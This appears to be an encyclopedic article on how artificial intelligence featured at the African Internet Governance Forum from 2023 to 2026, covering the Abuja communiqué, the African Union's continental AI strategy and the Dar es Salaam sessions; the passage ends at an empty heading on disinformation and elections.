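# Artificial intelligence at the African Internet Governance Forum, 2023 to 2026

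## What the African Internet Governance Forum is and how AI reached its agenda

The African Internet Governance Forum (AfIGF) is a yearly open meeting on internet policy in Africa. Officials, companies, engineers, academics, campaigners and members of parliament take part on equal terms, an arrangement known as multistakeholder. Their agreements do not bind governments. The UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) and the African Union Commission, the African Union's executive arm, convene the forum with the host country. AI came onto the programme in the early 2020s as one topic among many. The forum met in Abuja (2023), Addis Ababa (2024), Dar es Salaam (2025) and Accra (2026). By the 2026 meeting, AI governance was the main subject of the training school that precedes the forum.

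### Origins and structure

The forum grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. One of the summit's most disputed subjects was who should govern the internet. Makane Faye, then secretary of the AfIGF, recounts this history in the *Manual for the Development of National and Regional IGFs in Africa* (2019), written for PRIDA, a joint African Union and European Union project. A UN working group found that no existing body dealt with global questions of internet policy, and it proposed a forum where all interested parties could discuss them. The UN Secretary-General announced that forum, the global IGF, in July 2006. According to the IGF, the summit wanted a place for discussion, with no oversight role and no part in the daily running of the internet.

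The same working group defined internet governance as the shared principles, rules and procedures that shape "the evolution and use of the Internet". This definition is broad enough to cover almost any technology that runs on the network, including AI.

UNECA, the African Union Commission and several African regional bodies founded the AfIGF in September 2011, during a global IGF meeting in Nairobi. The first conference followed in Cairo in 2012. Sorene Assefa, who coordinates the secretariat, says in Registry.Africa's *Africa Internet Governance Forum (AfIGF)* that there are now 39 national and five sub-regional forums beneath the continental one. UNECA now hosts the secretariat and works closely with the Commission. In 2019, when Faye wrote, the Commission was the host and UNECA supported it.

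The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, a body of volunteers, prepares the content of each meeting and has a programme committee. Under the rules that Faye set out, it has 17 members: the conveners of the five sub-regional forums, ten people selected by a nominating committee, and one representative each from the African Union Commission and another African intergovernmental organisation. The forum adopted its first charter in 2017, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Sixth AfIGF Adopts African Internet Governance Forum Charter in Egypt*. Under the charter of November 2024, the ten selected members include two from each sub-region and serve for two years (Opportunity Desk, 2025). In the 2025 round, the secretariat received 146 nominations from 39 countries for these ten places, according to Bukedde's *Africa IGF MAG gets new leadership*, and Alhagie Mbow, a Gambian member of parliament, became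 chair.

Governments weigh more in the forum's finances than in its meeting rooms. Only a government or one of its institutions can bid to host, and from the fourth conference onward the African Union and the host countries have been the main sponsors. Yet Mactar Seck of UNECA told the 2023 global IGF that most participants in such forums come from civil society, business and academia, and that governments need a better understanding of what the forum is for. (The source is a machine-made summary, Digital Watch's *UNECA Role in the Internet Ecosystem in Africa*.)

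The parliamentary track partly fills that gap. It is meant to brief legislators on digital policy and prepare them for the global IGF, and it ran in Malawi in 2022 and again in Abuja. Young people have the African Youth IGF, which met the day before the main forum in 2023. The organisers added tracks for children and judges in 2026.

The African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG) takes place just before the forum. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, convenes it with the African Union Commission and the policy institute Research ICT Africa. The first school met in Durban in 2013. According to AfriSIG's *African School on Internet Governance 2026* (2026), applicants need relevant professional experience, and a place costs 2,000 US dollars unless the organisers can offer support. The school's best-known component is the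 practicum, in which participants from different sectors draft a policy text and negotiate until they agree on it. AfriSIG reports that several members of parliament took part in the 2023 school, which ran from 13 to 18 September. One of them, Sam George of Ghana, later called it a boot camp, with sessions from eight in the morning to eight at night and assignments due at five the next morning.

### From a workshop proposal to the global forum

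Ideas reach the forum as session proposals. For the September 2023 meeting, the organisers accepted proposals from 12 June to 7 July. The 2026 timetable was similar, with a month for proposals and then a review in July and August. Applicants had to fit their session to at least one theme from a list. Media Rights Agenda's *Africa IGF Issues Call for Session Proposals and Speakers for AfIGF 2026* lists AI and emerging technologies first.

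At the session, a rapporteur fills in a standard template with a summary of the presentations and any recommended actions, including who should carry them out and a timeframe. Shortly before the conference closes, the organisers compile the main conclusions into an outcome document for the participants. The Abuja meeting issued a communiqué, and the 2025 meeting issued the Dar es Salaam Declaration. Under the procedure Faye described, the secretariat finishes the full report in February or March of the following year and sends it to the global IGF's secretariat in Geneva, which posts it online.

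Legislators have a quicker route. The Internet Governance Forum's plan for the 2023 parliamentary track, *The Contribution of Parliamentarians to Shape Digital Trust on the African Continent* (2023), called for key messages that would feed into the global IGF's parliamentary track in Kyoto a few weeks later.

No step in this chain creates an obligation. The global IGF does not legislate either. It describes the closing "Messages" from its Kyoto meeting as a summary of points raised, and they do not necessarily reflect the views of the UN Secretariat. The AfIGF can therefore have an effect only through people who take its conclusions home and have the power to act on them. In a 2019 review, Faye listed the low visibility of the forum's outcomes among its weaknesses, and at the Kyoto meeting an audience member was still asking for a way to hold countries and other participants to account.

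### AI at the forum before Abuja

AI was already on the programme in 2022, when Africa IGF listed a workshop on what AI could do for farming, health care, public services and finance, and on the harm it could cause without good policy. The organisers linked it to the African Union's consultations at the time on a continental AI strategy, which the AU's Executive Council adopted in July 2024. The workshop was part of a training series that the global IGF's secretariat ran with Microsoft. Two of the three speakers and one of the two moderators worked for Microsoft.

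### The 2023 meeting in Abuja

The twelfth AfIGF met at the Transcorp Hilton in Abuja, Nigeria, from 19 to 21 September 2023. Its theme was "Transforming Africa's Digital Landscape: Empowering Inclusion, Security and Innovation". Africa IGF's *Call for Sessions* (2023) and the closing communiqué both give these dates and this theme, but some press reports differ. TechTrends' *African Internet Governance Forum (AfIGF) Kicks Off in Abuja, Nigeria* (2023) calls it the eleventh edition and gives a theme about the African Union's Data Policy Framework. This seems to be a confusion with that year's AfriSIG, which was the eleventh school and worked on that framework. Nwabuko (2023) gives the closing date as 25 September.

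The communiqué lists 1,417 people present in Abuja, 1,683 online and 17 members of parliament. Lillian Nalwoga, who then chaired the advisory group, said in Kyoto that almost the same total had registered, so actual attendance may have been lower.

Two sessions dealt with AI directly. The first was a youth workshop on 18 September, which the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Youth Track* (2023) describes. The organisers named bias, opacity, misinformation and exclusion as risks, and argued that these matter especially in Africa because inclusion there depends on diverse data and languages. Their discussion questions covered young people's privacy, the effect of AI on jobs and education, and how to make AI systems accountable while respecting the "sovereignty of local communities". A more specific question was how to weigh transparency against developers' trade secrets, particularly in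 regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

The second session, on 19 September, was for members of parliament and concerned responsible AI. Its questions covered regional cooperation on norms and how to keep AI safe, fair and consistent with human rights. Of the six speakers on the programme, three came from companies (Google, the consultancy EY and the security firm Kaspersky), two from UN agencies and one from the University of Auckland. None came from an African government or an African research institute. A separate session on disinformation followed, and its speakers included one from Meta. Its description does not mention AI-generated fakes.

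AI received less attention elsewhere. AfriSIG's 2023 curriculum listed it under "emerging issues", beside climate change and the geopolitics of internet governance. The practicum was about the Data Policy Framework, the African Union's common guidance on governing data, and according to Sam George, the school's text led directly into the parliamentary discussions. This helps explain why the legislators left Abuja talking mostly about data.

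### What speakers reported

Little record survives of what people said in the AI sessions. The best substitute is a transcript of the African Union's open forum at the global IGF in Kyoto in October 2023, where organisers and participants reported back on the Abuja meeting. The transcript is available from Digital Watch, an online service that covers digital policy meetings.

Mariam Jobe, reporting for the youth forum, said participants had discussed artificial intelligence, the need for safe places to report cybercrime, the importance of ethical frameworks "tailored to the African context", and the lack of comprehensive data laws in many African countries. She did not explicitly say that the ethical frameworks were meant for AI. The summary above the transcript links them to AI, which is probably right because the youth forum had held a whole workshop on ethical AI. Jobe described the frameworks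 only in general terms, without giving principles or naming a body to write them.

George, reporting for the members of parliament, described the tension between data sovereignty (the claim that African states or communities should set the terms for the use of their data) and the need to move data across borders. He gave the example of Jumia, an online retailer that he described as a Nigerian company working in about 16 African countries, which would struggle if each country had its own incompatible rules. The legislators accepted that states should protect sensitive national data. They also thought that no country could manage without cross-border flows, and wanted parliaments to harmonise their laws along the lines of the African Union's framework. George did not mention AI, but the argument applies to it as well, because developers who want to train systems on African data will often need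 it from more than one country.

There is even less on record about jobs. The youth workshop had the question on its agenda, but no report of the answers has come to light. In Kyoto, according to Digital Watch's summary, one lawmaker with a technical background worried that fears of job losses would distract legislators from adapting quickly. Another speaker, with 40 years in technology, pointed out that genomics had not eliminated medical jobs. A third speaker thought AI and blockchain were distractions when a country faces a public health crisis. These were individual remarks from the floor, and it is not clear that any reflects a discussion in Abuja.

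### What the communiqué contained

The firmest evidence is the communiqué, which Dariem, in *Organisation Identifies Cybercrime as Threat to Africa’s Digital Transformation*, reproduced in full for the broadcaster Voice of Nigeria. Six of its sentences concern AI. In them the participants:

- called for AI products built from African datasets, with models fitted to the region's own problems;
- expected that the use of African data would lead to new solutions;
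- described responsible AI practices and inclusive data handling as crucial to fairness and transparency;
- wanted governments to pass laws that promote ethical AI principles and make inclusivity a priority in data;
- regretted the lack of AI research focused on Africans;
- asked governments to pay for research and for AI capabilities in the region.

The demand for African datasets is partly an answer to algorithmic bias, although the word "bias" does not appear. Algorithmic bias means systematically worse results for some groups, often because they were missing from the data a system learned from. The demand is also for AI that Africans build and profit from. The participants did not separate these two aims, but one can be achieved without the other. For example, a foreign company could collect more African data and make its product fairer without creating an African AI industry.

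Most of these points reflect a concern that Africa has too little AI. None covers job losses from AI, although the communiqué calls for urgent investment in a digital workforce, and none covers large-scale harm from the most capable systems. The participants also urged ratification of the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, and recommended the free flow of data. They did not use the term "data sovereignty", which had been prominent among the legislators.

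The AI clauses are weak as instructions to governments. They set no deadline and do not say which ethical principles the laws should contain or how much money research should get, although the rapporteurs' template includes implementers and a timeframe. An official of the Nigerian Communications Commission who presented the results in Kyoto repeated the clause on ethical AI laws nearly word for word, but left out the one on African datasets and reduced the appeal for research to a general remark about emerging technologies. The commission's head, Umar Danbatta, had urged participants to carry out the recommendations in their own countries before the next forum (Tech Economy, 2023), but he had no means of making them do so.

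AI was also easy to miss in Abuja. An account of the meeting written for APC by Onyekachi Okoro Emmanuel of the Media Awareness and Justice Initiative, a Nigerian group, discusses coverage, the cost of access, community networks and electronic waste, but does not mention AI.

### The evidence

For Abuja, the programme texts and communiqué are good sources for what organisers planned and participants agreed, but the recordings and reports needed to establish what anyone said are poor. Many online summaries of such sessions are machine-generated and need checking against the speakers' words. Digital Watch warns that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of its own, and it filed the African Union's Kyoto session under the title of a different event, *Resilient and Responsible AI*, which makes the discussion look far more concerned with AI than it was.

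## The African Union's AI strategy and the 2024 forum in Addis Ababa

Ten months after the Abuja meeting, the African Union adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), a non-binding policy of more than 60 pages. It covers most of what the Abuja participants had asked for, including African datasets, ethical rules and research funding, but the documents show little sign that the forum influenced it.

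### How the strategy was made

Work on the strategy began in 2019, when African communications ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked for a working group on AI, whose tasks included studying a common African position. The group, chaired by Egypt, first met in February 2021 and then largely dropped out of view, according to the legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo in *Strategy as Governance* (2025). In May 2022 it emerged that the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, was drafting a strategy with a panel of experts on emerging technologies. It was unclear whether this was part of the working group's process or separate from it.

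Work on the strategy sped up in November 2023, when the ministers approved an outline. The Executive Council, where all member states have a seat, endorsed the outline and told the African Union Commission to work faster.

The Commission then held online consultations from 19 to 24 April 2024. Its announcement, the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024), invited anyone interested to join. The four themes were opportunities, risks, capabilities and cooperation. Each session set aside 30 minutes for a panel and an hour for questions and comments from the audience. People could also send written answers until 25 April. The draft is dated May, so the drafters had five weeks at most to use what they received.

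In the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Commission credits UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, with technical and financial support. The adopted text mentions only the technical support. UNESCO's work appears throughout both versions, especially its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

The May draft had 14 action areas and the final text has 15. The new area is information integrity, meaning the accuracy and reliability of public information, which already had a section in the draft. The final summary no longer lists freedom of expression among the things AI could promote or ethnic minorities among the groups at risk of discrimination, and it omits the draft summary's call for AI businesses to carry out human rights due diligence. It is unclear whether member states asked for these cuts. The body of the adopted text still rules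 out discrimination by ethnic origin (p. 28), so the cuts may mainly be a change of emphasis.

The ministers endorsed the strategy in June, and the Executive Council adopted it in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024.

Yilma and Wodajo call the process behind the African Union's AI strategy "rushed and opaque", and errors in the document suggest that it was at least rushed. The strategy says AI could contribute up to 1.5 trillion dollars to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP" (p. 17), but elsewhere gives the continent's combined GDP as about 3.4 trillion dollars (p. 24), which would make the share roughly 44%. It also misprints the year in a forecast for the African free-trade area as "20250" (p. 43).

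The hurry was probably due to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, including AI governance, which member states were due to conclude that September. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the Commission, told the Executive Council that the strategy and a companion document, the African Digital Compact, would "serve as advocacy instruments" in the negotiations. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that governing AI within Africa was not the primary goal, though they find the text inconsistent about its purpose. Their conclusion seems to explain the timing, but it is harder to reconcile with the strategy's programme of work, which runs to 2030.

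### Whether the forum had a part in it

The adopted strategy does not mention the AfIGF. The contributors listed on page 2 come from the Commission and other African Union bodies, regional economic communities, the African Development Bank and UN agencies, along with a few other experts. None is listed as representing the forum.

The closest link is Mactar Seck of UNECA, which hosts the forum's secretariat. He is listed as a contributor and was due to speak at the fourth consultation, on 24 April. The invitation, *Fostering Regional & International Cooperation and Multistakeholder Collaboration* (Gachungi, 2024), includes a question about how to increase African participation in global AI discussions. But Seck took part for UNECA, which has its own AI programme, and nothing shows that he was passing on the forum's conclusions.

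Individual AfIGF participants may well have joined the open sessions or filled in the forms, but the strategy does not list who did. The similarity to the Abuja communiqué is weak evidence, since demands for African data and research funding were common by 2024.

*An In-Depth Analysis of the AU-AI Continental Strategy*, from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, accepts that the Commission engaged experts from across the continent but finds that it did not adequately consider the most vulnerable users. These users attend neither forums nor consultations, and a six-day online consultation would have had difficulty reaching them.

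### What the strategy contains

The summary sets out five focus areas: using AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating within and beyond Africa, and attracting investment (pp. 3–4). A later list adds governance and regulation as a sixth (p. 29). The 15 action areas (pp. 4–5) divide roughly as follows:

- four promote the use of AI in government, priority sectors and business, and support start-ups;
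- three cover data and computing, skills, and research;
- four cover regulation, information integrity, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security;
- four cover investment, regional cooperation, global AI governance and foreign partnerships.

As in Abuja, much of the concern is that Africa has too little AI. The strategy reports that the continent has 1.8% of the world's large data centres and that existing centres meet only about a tenth of African demand (p. 45). Its first guiding principle, "Local First" (p. 28), is that AI in Africa should mainly address African problems and draw on local talent. CIPIT welcomes this as a move away from Western-centred policy, but wants specific guidance on how to apply it.

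The timetable starts with preparation in 2024. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, the African Union and its members are to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies and raise money. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects starts in 2028 (pp. 60–61). The AfriSIG school assessed the strategy in 2026, at the end of the first phase.

The strategy has no overall budget. It calls for African governments and companies to provide most of the investment, to ensure "sovereign AI capabilities" (p. 55). It also calls for a regional fund with international and philanthropic money, and two financing forums by 2030 (p. 58).

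### How it classes risks

The African Union divides the main risks into four classes: environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks, and risks to African values (pp. 25–26). Security has a separate section. The table shows where six of the main concerns fall and what the African Union proposes for each.

| Risk | Class | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | System-level (p. 25) | Update laws to cover algorithmic discrimination (p. 21); assess systems before and after release (p. 52) |
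| Job losses | Structural (p. 25) | Study the labour market and write national policies (p. 48) |
| Disinformation | African values (p. 26) | Teach media literacy; regulate digital platforms (p. 51) |
| Culture and language | African values (p. 26) | Support AI in African languages (p. 52) |
| Environment | Environmental (p. 25) | Build green data centres (p. 45) |
| Security | Separate section (pp. 53–54) | Create an expert group and a centre of excellence; hold a yearly conference (p. 54) |

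This list is much fuller than the one in the Abuja communiqué. The strategy acknowledges that AI's effects on jobs in Africa are "not well understood" (p. 36).

The most distinctive risks are cultural. AI systems may appropriate or misrepresent indigenous knowledge, and generative models built in English may spread "advanced countries' worldviews" (p. 52) at the expense of African languages and cultures. The environmental risks include carbon emissions, electronic waste, and data centres' use of fresh water for cooling, which matters most where water is already scarce.

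The strategy sets no order of priority. It recommends "risk-based" regulation (p. 34) but does not say which uses of AI are the most dangerous or whether governments should ban any. A ministry with a small staff would get little help from it in deciding where to start.

In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center on AI Governance has since borrowed the four classes to describe the risks Africa faces. The centre did not adopt them quite independently, because Rachel Adams, who contributed to the strategy, has also written for the centre.

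### What it says on frontier AI risk

Frontier AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, through misuse or loss of human control. The African Union's AI strategy has no section on it, but parts of the strategy discuss closely related risks.

The first is a list of threats from generative AI (p. 53). It covers cyberattacks, fraud and other digital crime, political damage from synthetic media, and physical harm as AI becomes part of "critical infrastructure and military systems". A footnote gives the source as a British government paper on frontier AI, though the surrounding text ties the list to African elections and violence. The strategy adds a military scenario in which an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its threat posture, and the other responds in kind (p. 54).

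The second is a proposed ethics board, which would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies (p. 35). This is a strong measure on paper, but companies outside Africa develop most of these systems, and the drafters do not explain why those companies would apply or what would happen if they did not.

The Commission is to lead Africa's participation in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI" (p. 58), a phrase the strategy does not explain. The strategy does not list loss of human control as a separate risk, though it mentions a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked states to maintain human control over AI (p. 19).

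### Why data protection laws come first

The strategy's plan for regulation has five parts (pp. 32–33). Governments should apply and amend the laws they already have, identify gaps, write national AI strategies, introduce tools such as impact assessments, and support continuing research. Possible gaps include protection for gig workers and approval of AI as a medical device. The strategy calls full implementation of existing laws "a crucial first step" (p. 32). The laws it lists include those on consumer protection, competition, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but much of the regulation will probably rely on data protection law.

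Akana and King'ori give several practical reasons for regulating AI through data protection law in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. AI systems collect and process large amounts of personal data, so a data protection authority can often act without waiting for an AI law. Some African data protection laws already restrict automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Authorities in Senegal and Morocco have used their powers against facial recognition. Regulators also have few other laws to use. Yilma and Wodajo, writing in 2025, knew of only two African countries with AI bills under way, Morocco and Ethiopia.

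This approach has limits, since data protection laws can do little about lost jobs or a chatbot that works badly in Hausa. The drafters see part of the problem and want separate legal protection against algorithmic bias (p. 21). Data protection laws have also rarely been enforced against AI. At continental level, the Malabo Convention was adopted in 2014 but did not enter into force until 2023, and Akana and King'ori count only 15 ratifications among 55 member states.

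The strategy also calls for better protection of personal data and more data for developers, two aims that can conflict. Like the members of parliament in Abuja, it favours moving data between African countries (p. 46). It leaves each government to decide on data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country, and states only that national data policies should "address issues of localisation" (p. 46).

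### The forum in Addis Ababa

The thirteenth AfIGF, the first after the strategy's adoption, met at the UN Conference Centre in Addis Ababa from 20 to 22 November 2024. Its theme was "Building Our Multi-Stakeholder Digital Future for Africa". UNECA's *13th Africa Internet Governance Forum (AfIGF 2024)* (2024) mentions AI only as an example of "emerging technologies", at the end of a list of topics that starts with cybersecurity.

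The fullest account comes from the African Union's open forum at the global IGF in Riyadh on 17 December, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 African Union Open Forum 2024* (2024). Sorene Assefa of the AfIGF secretariat reported over 430 delegates, 154 of them women, from 43 member states. This is less than a third of the attendance given in the Abuja communiqué, though the two counts may not be comparable. Assefa said preparations had started late.

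The 44 workshops covered nine sub-themes, one of which was AI and emerging technologies. The main sessions dealt with disinformation and internet shutdowns, cybercrime, security in the digital economy, and e-government; none was devoted to AI. A high-level session discussed the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted in September. Assefa's report does not mention the continental strategy, which does not seem to have dominated the meeting.

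Data was again a major topic at the training school, AfriSIG, which ran from 14 to 19 November 2024. Assefa said that its practicum was on data governance and cross-border data flows under the African Union's Data Policy Framework.

Most of the demands about AI came from the youth forum on 20 November, which drew over 100 people in person and about 100 online. Amina Ramalan reported that participants wanted African solutions to African problems, including the use of local languages in AI. The request for local languages matches the strategy's section on language, but Ramalan did not say it was about the strategy.

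Members of parliament had sessions on 20 and 21 November, including one with AfriSIG and one with young people, according to the Internet Governance Forum. Their representative in Riyadh, a member from Malawi, said they were ready to legislate, "maybe on the issues of AI". She did not name a law or mention the strategy.

Wisdom Donkor of the Africa Open Data and Internet Research Foundation proposed a session on what "just AI" means for Africa and how regional and global instruments could complement each other in achieving it. The proposal is on Sessionize, the website that hosted the 2024 programme, but it is undated and may belong to another year's forum.

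Reports on the Addis Ababa meeting do not include what speakers in the AI workshops asked of the strategy. UNECA promised a communiqué on the event website, but its page for the forum links only to an information note, a draft programme, photographs and videos. It is therefore uncertain whether the participants agreed on any text about AI, and the Abuja communiqué remains the better record of a collective position.

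### The African Union's report in Riyadh

According to the transcript of the December session, Waleed Hamdi, head of the Commission's information society division, said that the Council had endorsed the continental AI strategy in July 2024 with UNESCO's support, and that it was now available. (The transcript has "EU" for "AU" throughout this passage.) Digital Watch's summary of the session wrongly lists the development of this strategy among upcoming initiatives. The strategy still in preparation was on cybersecurity.

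Hamdi also said that the AI strategy and the African Digital Compact had measurable, time-bound commitments with clear owners, and that both came with implementation plans. The published AI strategy falls short of this description. The Commission still has to write a five-year implementation plan (p. 6), the indicators for tracking progress have yet to be developed (p. 61), and most of the detailed actions have no named owner. Hamdi may have been referring to a separate plan.

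Seck said UNECA was helping governments with national AI policies and had agreed with Mozambique to hold an African AI summit there before June 2025. It also planned to train officials and young people through an AI centre in Congo, and to work with UNESCO on a single ethics guideline for the continent. Seck reported that the share of Africans online had risen by only one percentage point in a year, to 38%. The strategy's plans for AI in farming and schools will not reach most people unless that share rises much faster.

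### Later texts and the problem of overlap

Two more continental documents followed within nine months of the strategy's adoption. In February 2025, AUDA-NEPAD released a Continental AI Roadmap during the African Union summit in Addis Ababa. The experts behind it belong to APET, the nine-member African Union panel mentioned in the 2022 reports of a draft strategy. Yilma and Wodajo note that the roadmap's publishers described it as a "complementary resource", and they found that it offers only high-level recommendations on governance.

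The second document, the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (AI Expo Africa, 2025), came out of a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. It has three stated aims: to use AI to make African economies more competitive, to make Africa a leader in ethical and inclusive AI, and to foster responsible development and use. The African Union and almost all its members signed it. The signatories also backed an African AI Scientific Panel, which would gather evidence on risks and economic effects. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in the panel, because the Global Digital Compact already provided for an international one with a similar role. The continental strategy had also proposed an advisory board on AI whose duties included research (p. 35).

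CIPIT argues that so many documents could undermine one another. Each government can choose the priorities that suit it, and some may ignore the African texts and copy the European Union. Yilma and Wodajo also worry about copying the EU and point to Ethiopia, whose draft law largely follows the EU's AI Act. The strategy itself encourages this, since it recommends learning from the EU's act and from Canadian and British AI laws (p. 32), although Canada had not passed its bill and Britain had not formally introduced one.

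The closest thing to a reply is in the documents, where the roadmap's publishers call it complementary and the leaders in Kigali declare their text to be in line with the strategy. AUDA-NEPAD also had experts on the strategy's task force (p. 16), so the two tracks were at least in contact. Akana and King'ori found that several national strategies written before the continental one already shared many of its principles, which suggests that the texts may not lead governments to very different policies. Duplicated work is the more likely problem, because several planned boards and panels would need money and qualified staff, and the strategy describes African AI expertise as scarce (p. 26).

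## The 2025 forum in Dar es Salaam and Africa's place in global AI rules

Eight weeks after the Kigali summit, the organisers of the fourteenth AfIGF planned another continental AI body, to coordinate Africa's input on global AI rules. The forum met in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, from 29 to 31 May 2025, under the theme "Empowering Africa's Digital Future". Its call for sessions listed AI and emerging technologies as one of five topics.

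The permanent secretary of Tanzania's communications ministry reported the forum's attendance at the global IGF in Lillestrøm, Norway, in June 2025. He said it had 1,097 participants from 67 countries, 49 of them African, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025). Most took part online.

### The main session on AI

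The Addis Ababa forum had no main session on AI. The organisers in Dar es Salaam scheduled one, "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity", in the plenary hall on 30 May, before the opening ceremony. They wrote in the programme that Africa should not remain "a passive recipient of global rules" but become "a co-author of international norms" (African IGF, 2025).

Alhagie Mbow, the advisory group's chair, was to moderate. The listed speakers were Namibia's ICT minister, an adviser to an Egyptian minister, and an AI adviser from the office of the UN technology envoy. This was a change from the parliamentary session on AI in Abuja, which had no speaker from an African government.

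The speakers had an hour for 14 questions. Several were about how African countries could gain a lasting role in the bodies that set AI rules and standards, and what institutions they needed to speak as a group. The organisers mentioned the UN, the Global Digital Compact and the Hiroshima Process, through which the G7 countries agreed voluntary guidance for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Another question was what prevents countries and regions from carrying out the African Union's AI strategy.

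The organisers also asked about the risks of depending on foreign AI systems, and whether open-source or regional infrastructure could offer an alternative. They did not specify the risks, but the organisers of a youth session later that day wrote in its description that foreign tools often fit African languages and cultures poorly. Open-source models would help with that, since African developers can adapt them without a supplier's permission, but running them still takes computing power that Africa mostly lacks. A workshop at the global IGF a month later, *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), addressed the same problem. African ministers later backed shared computing centres and African-trained models at a meeting in Cape Town, according to IT-Online.

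### Whether the planned outputs appeared

The main session was supposed to produce draft African principles for AI governance and a proposal for a "Pan-African AI Governance Coordination Mechanism". The mechanism would deal with global bodies such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the UN's advisers on AI. The organisers also wanted a list of priorities for training and innovation hubs.

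Neither the principles nor the proposal seems to have appeared. By November 2025, African IGF (2025) had posted no outcome document on the session's page. When the permanent secretary went through the forum's declaration in Lillestrøm, he mentioned neither. He did list the lack of a defined African position on digital governance among the continent's problems, and he mentioned a general promise of better coordination before global meetings, which may be all that remains of the proposal.

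A year later, African countries had not yet reached a common position. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), published that July, describes the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance as an important opening if African delegations arrive with a coordinated position. It also warns against negotiating over data, minerals and labour country by country, under pressure from the dominant AI powers. The African Union had adopted a communiqué on AI, peace and security on 16 April (Digital Policy Alert, *Communique on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but there is no clear link between it and the forum's proposal.

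The mechanism faced two difficulties. First, it overlapped with a continent-wide platform for sharing knowledge and coordinating policy tools, which the Kigali signatories had already proposed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration* (2025). Second, neither the OECD nor the G7 has an African member, so a coordinating body could lobby there but not vote. At the UN, African states have votes and already negotiate as a regional group.

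*Priorities for Africa* (2026), a brief from the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, argues that global rules are critical but not sufficient, because people experience AI's harms locally. It uses Kenya and Ethiopia to illustrate the consequences of weak institutions, and recommends national oversight of AI as well as an African Union role in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The argument seems right for most of the risks that the forum discussed. For example, a seat at global talks in Geneva would not help someone in Nairobi who was refused a loan by a biased system, unless a Kenyan regulator could act on the complaint.

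### How much of the programme was about AI, and which risks it covered

The published programme has 46 entries, excluding registration, meals and ceremonies. Nine count as AI sessions here because their titles contain "AI" or their descriptions are mainly about AI. The table groups these nine by the risks that the organisers presented as problems in the descriptions. A session can appear under several risks.

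| Risk | AI sessions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or exclusion | 5 | Racial bias in tools that advise judges |
| Dependence on foreign AI | 5 | Imported tools that do not suit local languages |
| Shortage of AI skills | 3 | Too little training for young people |
| Security | 2 | Keeping the domain name system stable |
| Disinformation | 1 | AI-driven campaigns in civic life |
| Job losses | 0 | |
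| Loss of human control | 0 | |

Two sessions did not mention any risk from AI. One was about using technology to reduce the stigma of mental illness, and the other launched a report on Tanzania.

The count is rough because it covers what organisers planned and misses AI sessions within some entries, such as the parliamentary track. It also understates disinformation, because a roundtable on elections dealt with generative AI but was mainly about other things. Still, the zeros are informative. When organisers wrote about AI and work, they expected new jobs and worried about missing skills, although the African Union's strategy lists job losses as a main risk.

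The zero for loss of control is more surprising because one session was called "Navigating the Singularity in Africa". Its organisers wrote that AI surpassing human cognitive abilities was moving "from theory to reality". They asked about local languages, bias, cybersecurity, broadband and whether Africans would become "passive data reservoirs", but not whether anyone could control such systems. Some African specialists choose this emphasis deliberately. At a roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, the Kenyan ambassador Philip Thigo wanted to define AI safety through African concerns rather than speculative futures. But if AI exceeds human abilities, Africans would share the consequences of a loss of control while having little say over the companies involved, so the subject fits the forum's concern about dependence.

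The session on courts gave the most concrete account of bias. Its organisers described Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison partly on the basis of a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the program's scientific validity or possible biases. A system trained on past arrests will learn any racial bias in those arrests and carry it into new cases. The organisers' second example, a false facial recognition match in Michigan, is probably a garbled version of the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. Both examples were American. The organisers planned a working group and a policy paper on safeguards for fair trials.

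The numbers in the session descriptions are the organisers' claims and need similar caution. One group wrote that foreign developers make 90% of the AI tools in use in Africa. Another wrote, without giving a source, that AI could add up to 2.9 trillion dollars to Africa's economic growth by 2030. That is nearly twice the figure in the African Union's strategy, and if it refers to yearly output, AI alone would have to nearly double Africa's economy in five years.

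The Tanzanian report came from an assessment of the country's readiness for AI. Officials and UNESCO were to launch the report on 29 May, and UNECA confirms that the launch took place. UNESCO designed the assessment method to help governments apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Assessors look for gaps in a country's laws, education and research, data and infrastructure, and ethical safeguards. The youth forum's representative, Amina Ramalan, said in Lillestrøm that such assessments were under way in more than 50 African countries, though that is probably the worldwide figure. Her main point was that they would achieve little without investment in computers, data, skilled people and policy.

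### Disinformation and elections

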